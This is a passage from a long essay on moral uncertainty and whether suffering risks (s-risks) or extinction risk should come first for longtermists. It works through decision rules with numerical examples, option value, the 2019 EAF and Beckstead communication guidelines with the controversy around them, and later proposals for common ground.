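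If he is right, a coalition against the worst futures should be easier to build than one for any particular utopia. But the conjecture is about how many kinds of future there are, not how likely they are. If there are 1,000 terrible futures with a 0.001% chance each and ten excellent ones with a 1% chance each, the excellent ones are ten times as likely overall. People also aim for futures they like, which could make a rare kind of future fairly probable.

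Agreeing that agony is bad also doesn't settle how bad it is compared with the loss of a good future. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) make a more useful comparison, between relieving suffering and promoting happiness. Relieving suffering matters more on some plausible views and equally on others, and they think there is no reasonable view on which it matters less. Anyone who is unsure which view is right should therefore give suffering somewhat more weight than a classical utilitarian would.

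They also warn against considering one moral question in isolation, using vegetarianism as an example. Some philosophers had argued that people who are unsure whether animals matter should avoid meat, because eating vegetables is permissible on every view. But buying beef leads farmers to raise more cows, and if those cows have fairly happy lives, refusing to buy it could be wrong on a total utilitarian view. The time and money that a strict diet takes could also go towards saving human lives. Similarly, hardly anyone objects to s-risk research as such, but the money for it could have gone towards preventing extinction, and on a symmetric view losing that work may be serious.

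### Four decision rules

The simplest rule is to act on **one's favourite theory**, the one that seems most likely. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, shows how this can go wrong. Jenny has 51% credence in one theory and 49% in another. Option A is worth 100 on the first theory and −100 on the second, option B is the reverse, and option C is worth 99 on both. Under this rule she would choose A, but C is almost as good if the first theory is right and far better if the second is.

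Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, add that the rule's result depends on how one counts theories. Suppose someone has 80% credence in a symmetric view and 20% in a suffering-focused one. If we divide the symmetric view into five versions with 16% each, perhaps differing slightly about animal minds, the suffering-focused view becomes the favourite, even though she hasn't changed her mind about anything.

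Another rule is to **maximise expected choiceworthiness**. An option's choiceworthiness under a theory is the strength of the moral reasons for choosing it if that theory is right. For each option, one multiplies its choiceworthiness under each theory by one's credence in that theory and adds up the results, then picks the option with the highest total. This takes account of how much is at stake. Jenny would choose option C, which scores 99, against 2 for A and −2 for B. But the rule requires a common scale for comparing the theories.

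**Variance voting** is for theories that have no common scale. It adjusts each theory's scores by subtracting their average across all the options and dividing by their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are. It then multiplies the adjusted scores by credences and adds them up as before. This is meant to give theories with equal credence equal influence.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord prefer variance voting to equalising the gap between each theory's best and worst options. They imagine Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism on which the worst possible outcome is ten billion people living in agony. She has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids all lying. Equalising the gaps would make a lie as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. Sophie would then not be allowed to lie to a murderer at her door to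 save her family. Variance voting gives less influence to theories that sort nearly every act into two categories.

The **moral parliament** is an imaginary assembly in which each theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. The delegates debate and bargain over what to do. Gloor gave some weight to expected value but more to this approach, because he thought maximising expected value would predictably leave downside-focused views with almost no influence.

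### A worked example

Suppose a donor can fund one of three projects: work to prevent extinction from causes other than AI, research on s-risks, or AI safety work that reduces both kinds of risk. The scores are invented but follow Gloor's judgements about which projects help on which views.

| | Extinction work | S-risk work | AI safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric view | 100 | 10 | 70 |
| Suffering-focused view | −20 | 100 | 50 |

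The next table gives the totals for several combinations of credences and rules. The first credence in each row is for the symmetric view.

| Credences and rule | Extinction work | S-risk work | AI safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20%, expected choiceworthiness | **76** | 28 | 66 |
| The same, with the suffering-focused scores multiplied by ten | 40 | **208** | 156 |
| 50% and 50%, expected choiceworthiness | 40 | 55 | **60** |
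| 80% and 20%, variance voting | **0.60** | −0.84 | 0.24 |
| 50% and 50%, variance voting | −0.11 | −0.09 | **0.20** |

On the original scale, a donor who mostly believes the symmetric view should fund extinction work. If we multiply the suffering-focused view's scores by ten, its ranking of the projects and the donor's confidence in it stay the same, but s-risk work now comes first by a wide margin. At 20% credence in the suffering-focused view, a multiplier above about 1.7 is enough to put AI safety ahead of extinction work, and one above 4.8 puts s-risk work first. We couldn't determine by experiment whether the right multiplier is 1 or 5.

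The example also shows a weakness in the appeal to robustness. Both s-risk work and AI safety work do good on both views, but the lowest score for AI safety is 50, compared with 10 for s-risk work. Someone who wants a project that almost everybody would value should therefore choose AI safety. Extinction work can still have the highest expected choiceworthiness, even though it does some harm on one of the views.

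AI safety's score of 50 on the suffering-focused view assumes that researchers take care to avoid the near misses that worried Gloor. Without such care, a score of 0 would be closer to his judgement, and AI safety's total at equal credences would be 35, below the 55 for s-risk work. AI safety ranks higher at equal credences only if its score on the suffering-focused view is above 40.

Variance voting gives the same winners as the original scale, and multiplying one view's scores by ten doesn't change them. But the winners do depend on which options are on the list. Suppose we add a reckless project that is bad on both views, scoring −1,000 on the symmetric view and −100 on the suffering-focused one. The symmetric view's scores are now so spread out that, once normalized, the original three projects barely differ on that view. With credences of 80% and 20%, s-risk work moves from last place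 to first, although nobody would choose the new project. Greaves and Ord note that including all possible options could avoid this, but that such a list is difficult to define.

In a moral parliament, the delegates might start with control over the budget in proportion to their seats. If the symmetric view has 80 seats and the suffering-focused view has 20, then without a deal they would spend 80% on extinction work and 20% on s-risk work. If benefits are proportional to spending, this is worth 82 on the symmetric view and 4 on the suffering-focused view. Splitting the budget equally between extinction work and AI safety is worth 85 and 15, so both sides gain. With 50 seats each, dividing the budget between their favourite projects is worth 55 and 40, while spending it all on AI safety is worth 70 and 50, so both sides gain from a deal here too. The delegates can make either deal without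 a common scale, because each side compares the options only by its own standards.

Gloor recommended asking whether it would be worth trying to reduce the uncertainty before choosing any of these projects. If the donor with credences of 80% and 20% could find out which view is right, she would always choose a project worth 100 points, compared with an expected 76 now. The answer is therefore worth at most 24 points to her, or 40 if her credences are equal. Philosophers might not find it in time, and Gloor noted that people who keep putting off firm conclusions risk never getting beyond judgement calls.

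### When one view swamps the others

Greaves and Ord found that, when populations are large, the total view may determine almost every choice for people who maximise expected choiceworthiness. On the total view, the value of an outcome is the sum of everybody's wellbeing, so the importance of preventing extinction increases without limit as the possible future population grows. The stakes are bounded on several rival views, including the average view, on which only average wellbeing matters, and person-affecting views, which count only people who already exist or will exist whatever we do. If the possible future population is large enough, any credence in the total view, however small, is therefore enough to decide the choice.

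In their numerical example, humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion new people per century. The present generation could give up 0.1% of its lifetime wellbeing to lower the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. The sacrifice is equivalent to losing seven million lives and saves an expected 700 million future ones. The case for the sacrifice on the total view is 99 times as strong as the case against it on a person-affecting view. Someone should therefore make the sacrifice if her credence in the total view is more than about 1% of her credence in the person-affecting view.

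The effect is even larger for space settlement. In another example, present people would have to accept a 10% lower quality of life for a century to settle 100,000 planets. A credence of about one in 100 million in the total view would be enough to favour settlement. Both examples assume that the theories agree about how much a given improvement matters for a person who already exists.

This weakens one argument from moral uncertainty for prioritizing s-risks, because on this rule, doubting that creating happy people is valuable hardly reduces the importance of extinction. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* shows that arguments from large numbers may still apply to some people who reject adding up wellbeing. If a large enough population is unaffected by our choices, the average view has nearly the same implications as a view on which a new life is good only if its wellbeing is above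 a certain level, and various egalitarian views become similar to prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse off. So large numbers could also strengthen the case for preventing miserable lives.

Greaves and Ord wrote that a theory could resist their argument only if its preference for risking extinction grew without limit as the threatened population grew. They doubted that any serious theory met this condition, except possibly some on which a life has to be well above neutral to count as good. Rozendal replied that asymmetric views can meet it too. If creating a miserable life is much worse than creating a happy one is good, and the future contains enough misery, then a larger future is worse.

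The future with 99% happy and 1% miserable lives shows how much depends on the choice of scale. Let a universe of only happy lives be worth 1, and suppose someone has 80% credence in the symmetric view and 20% in a view on which a miserable life counts *m* times as much as a happy one. If the two views agree about the value of happiness, the expected value of the mixed future is

0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × (0.99 − 0.01*m*)

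This is negative if *m* is above 491, so 20% credence in a suffering-focused view can be enough to make survival undesirable. A larger population multiplies both parts by the same number, so it cannot reverse the result.

But suffering could instead be equally bad on both views, with happiness worth less on the second. The mixed future is then worth 0.99/*m* − 0.01 on the suffering-focused view, which is never below −0.01. The future's expected value across both views therefore stays above 0.78, however large *m* is. This is the two-envelopes problem that also affected Christiano's discussion of average ratios. A suffering-focused view can swamp a symmetric one if we hold the value of happiness fixed, but not if we hold the badness of suffering fixed.

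Lexical views, on which no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering, create a further difficulty. If extreme suffering is infinitely bad on such a view, even a tiny credence in the view gives infinite weight to preventing s-risks. But one should probably also have some credence in a view on which letting humanity die out is infinitely bad. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord concede that when there are infinities on both sides, expected choiceworthiness is undefined, so the rule cannot be used to choose between options.

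Their main reply is that the same problem arises for uncertainty about facts. For example, it is hard to be completely certain that going to church has no chance of leading to an infinitely good heaven. Whatever solves the problem for factual uncertainty will probably solve it for moral uncertainty too. They also suggest that a lexical theory might only rank options, without saying how much better one is than another. Alternatively, it might agree with utilitarianism about the more important value and use the lesser one only to break ties. On a lexical view of suffering, agony would then be as bad as it is for a classical utilitarian, and happiness would count for almost nothing. That would prevent the lexical view from overriding everything else.

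Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, doubts that solutions for factual uncertainty will also work for moral uncertainty. Any moral theory can be given an amplified version that reaches the same verdicts for the same reasons but makes everything a thousand times as important. We can't tell the two apart by ordinary moral argument, so it would be overconfident to rule out the amplified version completely.

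In the worked example, if the donor moves one of her 20 percentage points of credence in the suffering-focused view to a version a thousand times as strong, s-risk work scores 1,027, AI safety about 566 and extinction work −124. If she also moves one of her other 80 points to a symmetric view amplified by the same factor, the two 1% credences together matter more than the remaining 98%. AI safety then scores highest at 1,265, followed by s-risk work at 1,127 and extinction work at 875.

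Variance voting prevents this, but Baker objects that it ignores real differences in what is at stake. He imagines someone who gives equal credence to Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to people in poverty and to Dudeism, a semi-serious religion about taking it easy. He thinks this person should devote far more of her resources to helping people than to bowling, but a rule that gives both views equal influence may not have that result. On this objection, a tenfold multiplier is a problem because the donor doesn't know whether it is right, and forcing the two views onto the same scale doesn't help the donor find out.

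### Should survival come first, to keep options open?

According to the argument from option value, if future people could discover which moral view is right, the present generation might only need to make sure that there are future people. Extinction is irreversible. If humanity survives, our descendants can think about ethics for much longer than we have, and if they conclude that settling space would create too much suffering, they can stay on Earth or expand very carefully. Gloor reported that some people therefore thought even a 1 to 20% credence in upside-focused views was enough to make preventing extinction the top priority.

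Gloor replied that the argument relies on future generations to prevent suffering in the futures where they are least likely to need to. If thoughtful and compassionate people control the future and are willing to change their minds, they will already have avoided most of the worst outcomes. He expected most future suffering to come from futures in which things go wrong unexpectedly and compassionate people lose control, so that nobody can use the option to prevent it.

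Suppose there is a 30% chance that careful people will control the future. On a suffering-focused view, a future they control is worth −10 if they settle space and 0 if they decide not to, while a future they don't control is worth −100. Without the option not to settle space, survival has an expected value of −73. The option raises this to −70, which removes only about 4% of the expected harm. If the chance of careful control were 90%, the option would raise the expected value from −19 to −10 and remove nearly half of the expected harm. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how confident we are that careful people will be in control.

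*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a 2023 post on the EA Forum, makes the same point and quotes others who agree, including Brauner and Grosse-Holz, who think option value adds little to their own case for reducing extinction risk. The post recommends devoting some resources now to improving the futures in which humanity survives, because we can't rely on later generations to prevent s-risks. It does not recommend allowing extinction.

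Some comments on the post were more pessimistic. One reader doubted that careful reflection would help much, because many people have values that could lead to terrible outcomes. They might accept enormous s-risks in return for enormous benefits, or want to punish their enemies severely. He compared this to an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips but first reflects at length on whether they should be green or blue. Another commenter noted that keeping options open also leaves open the possibility of losing control and ending up in a worst-case future.

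Gloor did give some weight to option value. Some s-risks would still be left to reduce after a long period of reflection. Future people might also make a major discovery, for instance about infinite amounts of value, and conclude that they could prevent far more suffering than we realise. And if many people come to hold upside-focused views after reflection, the future may be better by the standards of those views than it looks now. He concluded that option value makes preventing extinction considerably more important, but not the top priority for someone with only a small credence in upside-focused views.

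DiGiovanni added two ways in which humanity could survive but lose the option to correct its mistakes. People might settle space before they had reflected enough, and the vast distances between their civilisations would then make it hard to coordinate on anything, including preventing s-risks. Or AI systems might permanently take control from humans and then cause s-risks themselves. Option value is therefore a reason to avoid every irreversible loss of control, not only extinction.

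DiGiovanni also thought it might be easier to stop AI systems from causing s-risks than to ensure that they never want to disempower humans. If so, even someone who worries mainly about AI might do more good by working on s-risks. But AI rule without vast suffering would still rule out a much better future, so this reply is most persuasive to people who already give suffering extra weight.

In the worked example, even very effective option value would not put extinction work first for someone evenly divided between the two views. Suppose future generations could be trusted to prevent so much suffering that extinction work scored 0 instead of −20 on the suffering-focused view. Its total at equal credences would rise from 40 to 50, still below s-risk work at 55 and AI safety at 60. To overtake both, survival would have to do substantial good on the suffering-focused view, perhaps because humanity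 went on to prevent suffering elsewhere in the universe. For someone with only 20% credence in the suffering-focused view, extinction work comes first even with a score of −20.

### How much uncertainty is enough?

The priority s-risks deserve depends on how much credence someone gives to suffering-focused views. The table shows which of the original three projects ranks highest at each level of credence.

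| Rule | Extinction work wins | AI safety wins | S-risk work wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite theory | below 50% | never | above 50% |
| Expected choiceworthiness | below 30% | 30% to 55% | above 55% |
| The same, with suffering-focused scores multiplied by ten | below 4% | 4% to 11% | above 11% |
| Variance voting | below 36% | 36% to 61% | above 61% |

The claim that s-risks deserve some resources is well supported. At 20% credence on the original scale, s-risk work scores 28 and extinction work scores 76. But if the first million dollars in such a neglected field does three times as much good as the score assumes, s-risk work rises to 84, and the donor should fund it before returning to extinction work. The moral parliament also diverts some money to AI safety, which reduces s-risks, even though four-fifths of the delegates hold the symmetric view.

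The claim that s-risks deserve about as much attention as extinction depends on either roughly equal credence in the two views or a scale for comparing them that favours the suffering-focused one. This is reasonable for people who are undecided between the views, but for them the shared AI safety project is usually better than specialised s-risk work. In the *Discussion Thread* for the EA Forum's 2025 debate week, one participant similarly thought that improving the future, if tractable, was more robustly good than ensuring survival, and expected much AI risk work to do both.

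Under most of these rules, s-risks become the top priority only for someone with more than 50% credence in suffering-focused views, and such a person largely accepts those views already. The exception is the tenfold scale, on which 11% is enough. Someone with a mostly symmetric outlook could use that scale to conclude that s-risks are the top priority, but she would need a reason to choose it over a scale on which the two views agree about suffering, and none of the decision rules provides one.

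## From 2019: communication guidelines and the search for common ground

In a moral parliament, delegates can make a deal without first agreeing how to compare their views. In 2019, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), the parent organisation of the Foundational Research Institute, tried something similar with Nick Beckstead, a program officer at the large funder Open Philanthropy. They worked on advice about how longtermists on each side should write about the long-term future.

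According to EAF, the two camps had done little work together until 2018, although they shared many philosophical views and both worried about AI. EAF thought its research on s-risks had received less attention as a result. It had spent about four years trying to bring the camps closer together, partly by asking other effective altruists for feedback. In response, it decided to do less public moral advocacy and more research on how to reduce s-risks, which it considered more pressing anyway. It encouraged others working on s-risks to do the same.

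The change made it easier for other longtermists to help, because they can study how to prevent wars between AI systems without deciding how much suffering matters. But it didn't give people a new reason to prioritize s-risks if they expected the future to be so good that the suffering in it would hardly matter by comparison.

### Two sets of guidelines

EAF first published advice for its own side. In *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) recommended writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks without discussing how bad the future could be overall. They advised writers to consider whether anyone could conclude that causing human extinction might be good, and to allow for readers who distort the ideas when passing them on. Those who still wanted to discuss the fundamental questions should go beyond academic norms in presenting the best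 arguments against their own position and, where appropriate, mention that many effective altruists accept those arguments. The guidelines also covered promoting compromise and using vivid descriptions of suffering only where the point depends on them.

The main worry was about people who hold three beliefs at once:

1. The future will probably contain more bad than good.
2. One should always do what seems best from one's own narrow perspective, even against common sense and the values of most other people.
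3. One should take one's beliefs literally and look for unconventional ways to act on them.

Vollmer and his co-authors already discouraged the second belief and regarded the third as a core idea of effective altruism. They therefore asked people to advocate the first less, since some would hold the second whatever anyone said.

Discouraging pessimism also keeps the argument from people who would never act on their pessimism. Suppose that 2% of readers already hold the second and third beliefs. An essay that convinces 1,000 people that the future will be bad then produces about 20 who hold all three. Convincing only 500 people would reduce that number to 10, but so would persuading half of the 20 not to act alone, without keeping the argument from anyone. Discouraging pessimism makes most sense if the second belief is hard to change, or if even one violent person would be a disaster.

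Vollmer and colleagues also appealed to self-interest. They argued that attempts to cause extinction would probably fail or backfire and might well increase suffering. People might then refuse to work with anyone who cared mainly about suffering, including on AI. They expected careful communication to lead to joint retreats with AI researchers, advice from senior people and better access to large donors. They said nobody should lie, and that writers who could not reconcile cooperation with honesty should choose honesty. In a separate section, they ruled out violence in the name of reducing suffering.

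Beckstead (2019), in *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, gave the corresponding advice to other longtermists. They should acknowledge that the future might turn out very badly even if humanity avoids extinction, for example because of conflict between AI systems or because a single world power has bad principles. They should not leave readers thinking that longtermism is only about extinction, or that survival guarantees a nearly perfect future. They should also point out assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject, for instance that it is very valuable for many happy generations to exist.

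The organisations that endorsed the guidelines were Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Center for Applied Rationality and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group. The individuals were Nick Bostrom, Will MacAskill, Toby Ord and Carl Shulman. Ord had called negative utilitarianism a non-starter, and Shulman had argued that pleasure might take no more resources to produce than pain, so people could endorse the guidelines without giving suffering special weight.

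Beckstead recommended that writers mention ideas for reducing astronomical harms where appropriate, and he put this in bold because it was especially important to EAF. But he recommended it only to writers who felt comfortable doing it, thought it might help, had an audience open to unusual ideas, and also followed EAF's guidelines. He also told them not to support proposals they found unpromising. An endorser could therefore follow all the advice and still give no money to work on s-risks. The endorsements are good evidence that leading longtermists thought s-risks worth mentioning, but that is only slightly stronger than the claim that s-risks are bad on nearly every view.

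### EAF's concession

In their advice about balance, Vollmer and colleagues wrote that most researchers focused on reducing suffering expected, on empirical grounds, that the long-term future would be very positive. They wrote that the best case for focusing on s-risks therefore came from "fairly strong normative assumptions or neglectedness considerations".

Diplomacy may have influenced the wording, since the document was meant to discourage pessimism. But the document was advice to EAF's own side and had restricted circulation, and its advice fits what Gloor said elsewhere. In 2018 he put the dividing line for a downside-focused view at an N-ratio of very roughly 100. He later thought it less than 10% likely that a year of research by the wisest effective altruists would find the future bad in expectation for a classical utilitarian. He did not expect the median future to be great, but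 a few extremely good futures could still make the average very positive.

In the earlier example with an E-ratio of 1,000, even removing all future suffering did less good than the extinction project for a classical utilitarian. An N-ratio of 50, a fairly strong normative assumption, lowered the threshold to 2.4%. Neglectedness can also lower the threshold. If a project on s-risks costs a hundredth as much as the extinction project, it has to match only a hundredth of the benefit, so the classical utilitarian's threshold falls to about 1.25%. Unlike the effect of a moral belief, this advantage shrinks as other people fund the same work.

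The Center for Reducing Suffering calls a future without astronomical suffering a common denominator of almost all plausible value systems, and work on s-risks a good candidate for compromise between them. DiGiovanni likewise calls such work especially robust across moral views. The concession doesn't contradict these claims of broad appeal, but it does count against inferring from broad agreement that the work should be a high priority, because the people who knew the case best thought a high priority required more than that.

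EAF's appeal to donors at the end of 2019 was consistent with this. It said that supporting EAF made sense for people who thought its strategy was sound and who met at least one of three conditions: they gave significant credence to suffering-focused ethics, thought s-risks were not unlikely compared with very positive futures, or considered the work particularly neglected and reasonably tractable. A classical utilitarian could therefore qualify because of her empirical beliefs, but not merely because she disliked suffering.

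### A new definition

In its guidelines, EAF also announced a forthcoming definition of s-risks that focused on the outcomes with the highest expected badness. A very large future can meet the older definition by containing far more suffering than Earth has so far, yet be wonderful for almost everyone. About 100 billion people have ever lived. If each of 10²⁴ future people suffered a billionth as much as the average person has so far, the total would be 10,000 times all human suffering to date.

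Gloor's example was a galaxy-wide utopia in which people still have occasional headaches. Daniel's definition required severe suffering, which rules out headaches but not a future in which one person in a billion is in agony. Gloor gave two reasons for the change. If such futures counted as s-risks, people might conclude that s-risks were generally unimportant. They might also think that anyone worried about s-risks wanted to prevent the whole future, which he and his colleagues had never intended.

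The new definition instead compares each risk with expected future suffering. The table gives an example with invented figures.

| Possible future | Chance | Suffering if it happens | Expected suffering | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy galaxy with occasional headaches | 30% | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3% |
| Many planets like present-day Earth | 10% | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| War in which AI systems create suffering minds | 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 91% |

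In each of the three futures, total suffering could exceed all the suffering on Earth so far. Under the new definition, the war is clearly an s-risk, the Earth-like planets may be one, and the happy galaxy is not. This result depends on the forecast. If the war has only a 0.01% chance of happening, its share of expected suffering falls to 9% and the Earth-like planets' share rises to 88%.

The new threshold matters to people with symmetric views because they also have to ask what fraction of expected suffering a project could remove. With an E-ratio of 100, a classical utilitarian needs a project that removes more than 12.4%. Preventing a fifth of the risk of war would meet that threshold by removing 18%, but curing every headache in the happy galaxy would remove only 0.3%. The utilitarian can therefore discuss s-risks without treating a future she would welcome as a catastrophe.

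But the new definition compares suffering only with other suffering. Gloor hoped it would ensure that s-risks were never a rounding error for longtermists as a whole, if people could do something about them. It can't ensure this for every longtermist, because all future suffering together, including the 91%, is a rounding error for someone with a symmetric view who expects a million times as much good as bad.

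The Foundational Research Institute had already addressed part of the problem in June 2019 by updating a passage in the published text of Daniel's talk. The updated passage describes a universe in which a quarter is full of suffering and three quarters are full of happiness. Someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering might regard this outcome as humanity fulfilling its potential, which would make it an s-risk but not an existential risk. The institute also acknowledges in the passage that many people find it plausible that ensuring a flourishing future matters more than preventing the suffering, and it attributes its own different priority to its commitment to suffering-focused ethics.

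This passage was more candid about values, but its example makes a stronger case on symmetric views than it suggests. If the suffering is as intense as the happiness, a future in which a quarter of lives are unhappy is worth 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 of a perfect one, and making those lives happy would add the other 0.5. A classical utilitarian who expected this future would therefore value a one-point cut in the s-risk as much as a one-point cut in extinction risk. In the future with 1% miserable lives, it took a 49-point cut in the s-risk to match a one-point cut in extinction risk.

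The old definition still appears in the body of Daniel's talk, below the new one, and in the entry *Risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks)*.

### The grant and Knutsson's criticism

In July 2019 Open Philanthropy awarded EAF $1,000,000 over two years for research and general operations. Beckstead and one other staff member investigated the grant. Open Philanthropy wrote that it shared the aim of preventing suffering but had felt "ambivalent" about EAF's work, because speculative, suffering-focused work could do harm if communicated carelessly. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF and similar grantees to focus more on objectives that different value systems share.

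Knutsson (2019), a philosophy PhD student who had been a researcher at the Foundational Research Institute, thought the public should know what else had been going on. Stefan Torges, one of EAF's two executive directors, had sent him both sets of guidelines that July, when neither was public. Torges called them a "coordinated effort" and wrote that EAF would "promote future pessimism and s-risks to a lesser extent". In return, he expected more widely read authors to take EAF's perspective into account. EAF had already commented on important 80,000 Hours material and on Ord's forthcoming book about existential risk.

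Knutsson understood from their conversation that the guidelines bound people EAF employed or funded. He was also told, in effect, that he could probably get funding if he followed them. Eight days after sending the guidelines, Torges asked whether he had considered changing the title or abstract of his paper on the world-destruction argument, which a journal had already accepted. Knutsson refused, and Torges did not press him. Jonas Vollmer, the other executive director, later told him that he might have discouraged someone from posting about the paper on the EA Forum if the post had used a "world destruction" framing.

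Knutsson suspected that the grant served partly to silence pessimistic views. The guidelines discouraged the idea that the future will contain more bad than good. But they suggested that writers cite Beckstead's dissertation, which defends a very different view, and texts by several people who had endorsed Beckstead's own guidelines. After talking with a manager at EAF, Knutsson had the impression that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant without EAF's guidelines. He doubted that fear of violence was the whole reason for them, because the classical utilitarian views that some of the endorsers promoted can also imply that killing everyone would be right.

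Beckstead's document partly answers that last point. He warned longtermists too about naive consequentialism and acting alone, and suggested they cite work on moral uncertainty and moral trade. Knutsson did not accuse anyone at EAF of malicious intentions. But when he asked Open Philanthropy whether the grant had depended on the guidelines, it replied that it had nothing to add to its public page. Torges said he couldn't share further information. Knutsson (2019) reported in November that Torges had then told him EAF was not interested in engaging with him on the issue.

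EAF published both documents the following month, after some community members asked for transparency. It said it should have sought feedback more systematically and published the full text sooner. It defended the guidelines as part of its responsibility to ensure that people who came to prioritize s-risks through its writings would also be cooperative and reject violence. It also expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and gave Open Philanthropy's grant as an example.

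EAF and its funder thus both linked the money to a change in emphasis. A funder may reasonably pay for work it thinks useful and not for work it thinks harmful. None of this proves that Open Philanthropy required particular wording or citations, but the refusal to answer leaves the possibility open. Knutsson's objection is strongest where the advice covered academic papers by people EAF didn't employ, since philosophers are supposed to follow an argument even when its conclusion is unwelcome.

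The arrangement also makes later publications weaker evidence of what their authors believe. A suffering-focused writer who followed the guidelines may stress common ground because that is her considered view or because the guidelines advise it. Similarly, a longtermist book may mention futures full of suffering because its author thinks them important or wants to reciprocate. Decisions about money and careers are better evidence of what people consider a priority.

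### Was the exchange one-sided?

A reader on the EA Forum objected to the terms. The reader argued that classical utilitarians should already care about astronomical suffering, so they gave up little by mentioning it, but people with suffering-focused views had to cite arguments against their own position and soften their criticism of rival ones. The reader asked whether Beckstead had told anyone to mention the Asymmetry, lexical views or negative utilitarianism.

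He had not named any of them, but he had asked writers to flag assumptions that people with such views would reject, and he had recommended four texts on s-risks and downside-focused priorities. EAF replied that the two documents were fairly similar because both asked writers to represent their own views honestly and to mention moral uncertainty and the arguments that mattered to the other side. It thought balanced arguments would persuade more people in effective altruism anyway. Most of the feedback it had received was positive, and it promised to review the guidelines after a year and drop them if necessary. The reader accepted some of this and conceded that the exchange might be fair despite the difference.

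If longtermists lose almost nothing by mentioning s-risks and EAF values this highly, that is a good reason to trade, even if the two sides give up different amounts. Whether EAF gained depends on what it gave up. For someone who wants to reduce s-risks by any available means, a wider audience and better access to researchers could easily be worth not writing a few essays about pessimism, but the loss was much greater for someone who thinks the best way to reduce suffering is to change people's values. The reader made this point too, and suggested that two organisations might be better than one, with the second promoting suffering-focused views openly.

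An older idea was to compromise on values directly. Knutsson recalls, without being sure of the details, that Gloor and MacAskill once discussed whether effective altruists might adopt a middle position on which suffering matters two or three times as much as happiness. He doesn't know whether they agreed on anything. With an E-ratio of 100, such a compromise would have lowered the classical utilitarian's threshold from 12.4% to 6.1% or 4.0%. That is a real concession, but most projects would still fall short of the lower threshold. Bargaining over the weight on suffering would also have given nobody a reason to believe that the agreed weight was correct.

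### Baumann's four areas

In *Common ground for longtermists*, Baumann (2020) argued that the two sides had focused too much on their differences, especially over the value of preventing extinction. Nearly everyone on both sides wanted to improve the future humanity would have if it survived, and he described four areas where they could work on this together.

The first area of common ground was **better values**. This was moral advocacy again, but for values both sides already held. Longtermists largely agree that the wellbeing of all sentient beings matters, including animals, future individuals and possibly artificial minds. Few people outside the movement hold all these beliefs, so spreading them could serve everyone in it.

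Avoiding conflict is perhaps the clearest case. Large wars make s-risks, extinction and the collapse of civilisation more likely. Baumann hoped that technology would make compromise easier. Cultured meat, for example, could spare animals without asking people to change their diets.

**Foresight and prudence** meant letting careful moral reflection, rather than economic competition, guide the future, and studying powerful technologies before building them. His main example was work on the safety and governance of advanced AI. He also mentioned imprudent space settlement, which some people think could increase both extinction risks and s-risks.

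**Better political systems** could prevent a permanent totalitarian state or keep malevolent people out of power. Baumann thought this was clearly valuable from both perspectives but was unsure how much anyone could achieve.

Baumann left preventing extinction off the list because some suffering-focused people don't share that aim. He added that many other value systems do share it, and that working on it is not uncooperative. It might even reduce suffering, if efforts to prevent nuclear war made world politics more stable or if aliens with worse values would otherwise settle the same part of space. But the omission means his common ground includes only the part of longtermism that suffering-focused people can accept. A classical utilitarian could support all four areas and still spend most of her money on preventing pandemics.

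A year later, Baumann (2021) applied the same thinking to choosing projects. In an overview of suffering-focused priorities, he left out projects likely to cause great controversy or a backlash, such as trying to stop technological progress altogether, and advised people to seek common ground with other value systems.

### Common-ground proxies

Teo Ajantaival took this approach further in *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* (2025), an essay for the Center for Reducing Suffering. Ajantaival argued that people who want to reduce s-risks should usually aim for proxies, meaning more immediate goals whose achievement tends to make s-risks less likely.

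He had a psychological reason for this as well as a political one. Most people find it easier to work on a goal that is concrete, measurable and possible to complete. Reducing s-risks is abstract and never finished, and success may produce no visible result. Progress will also require help from many people with other priorities, who may resist if they think s-risks are taking resources away from their own causes. Ajantaival therefore looked for "common-ground proxies", which could reduce s-risks without everyone making that their explicit goal.

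He compared this to medicine. A doctor can recommend exercise and a better diet without knowing which disease a patient would otherwise get. Similarly, narrow moral concern, fanaticism, escalating conflict and sadistic leaders might each contribute to many kinds of s-risk. Ajantaival expected such factors to be much more dangerous in combination and concluded that we should keep them all at fairly safe levels rather than try to eliminate any one.

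That conclusion needs a further assumption. Suppose that an s-risk requires both a major conflict and a malevolent leader, each with an independent 40% chance, so the chance of both is 16%. Lowering each chance to 30% reduces the joint risk to 9%, but lowering just one of them to 20% reduces it to 8%. Spreading effort across both factors is better only if further reductions in the same factor become harder, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the danger of combinations. The example is also encouraging for cooperation, because a group that wants only to prevent war would halve this s-risk by halving the chance of a major conflict.

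Ajantaival gave two lists of proxies, one in terms of s-risks and the other in terms meant for a wider audience. Their main items match roughly as follows.

| In terms of s-risks | In common-ground terms |
|---|---|
| Promote concern for suffering | Make moral concern more inclusive |
| Promote cooperation and compromise | Promote cooperative norms for new technologies and avoid escalating conflicts |
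| Guard against malevolent people | Counter sadistic and vengeful tendencies among the powerful |
| Design AI systems to avoid the worst outcomes even when things go wrong | No close counterpart |
| Build the movement to reduce s-risks | No close counterpart |

The wider list changes some of the content. More inclusive moral concern might lead people to create vast numbers of happy digital minds, whereas more concern for suffering would make them careful about the unhappy ones. The list also doesn't specifically include the technical AI work that is most distinctive of s-risk research. Ajantaival warned against optimizing a proxy so hard that one loses sight of the real goal, and acknowledged that there was no clear consensus on which proxies were best.

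### Do shared projects make the label unnecessary?

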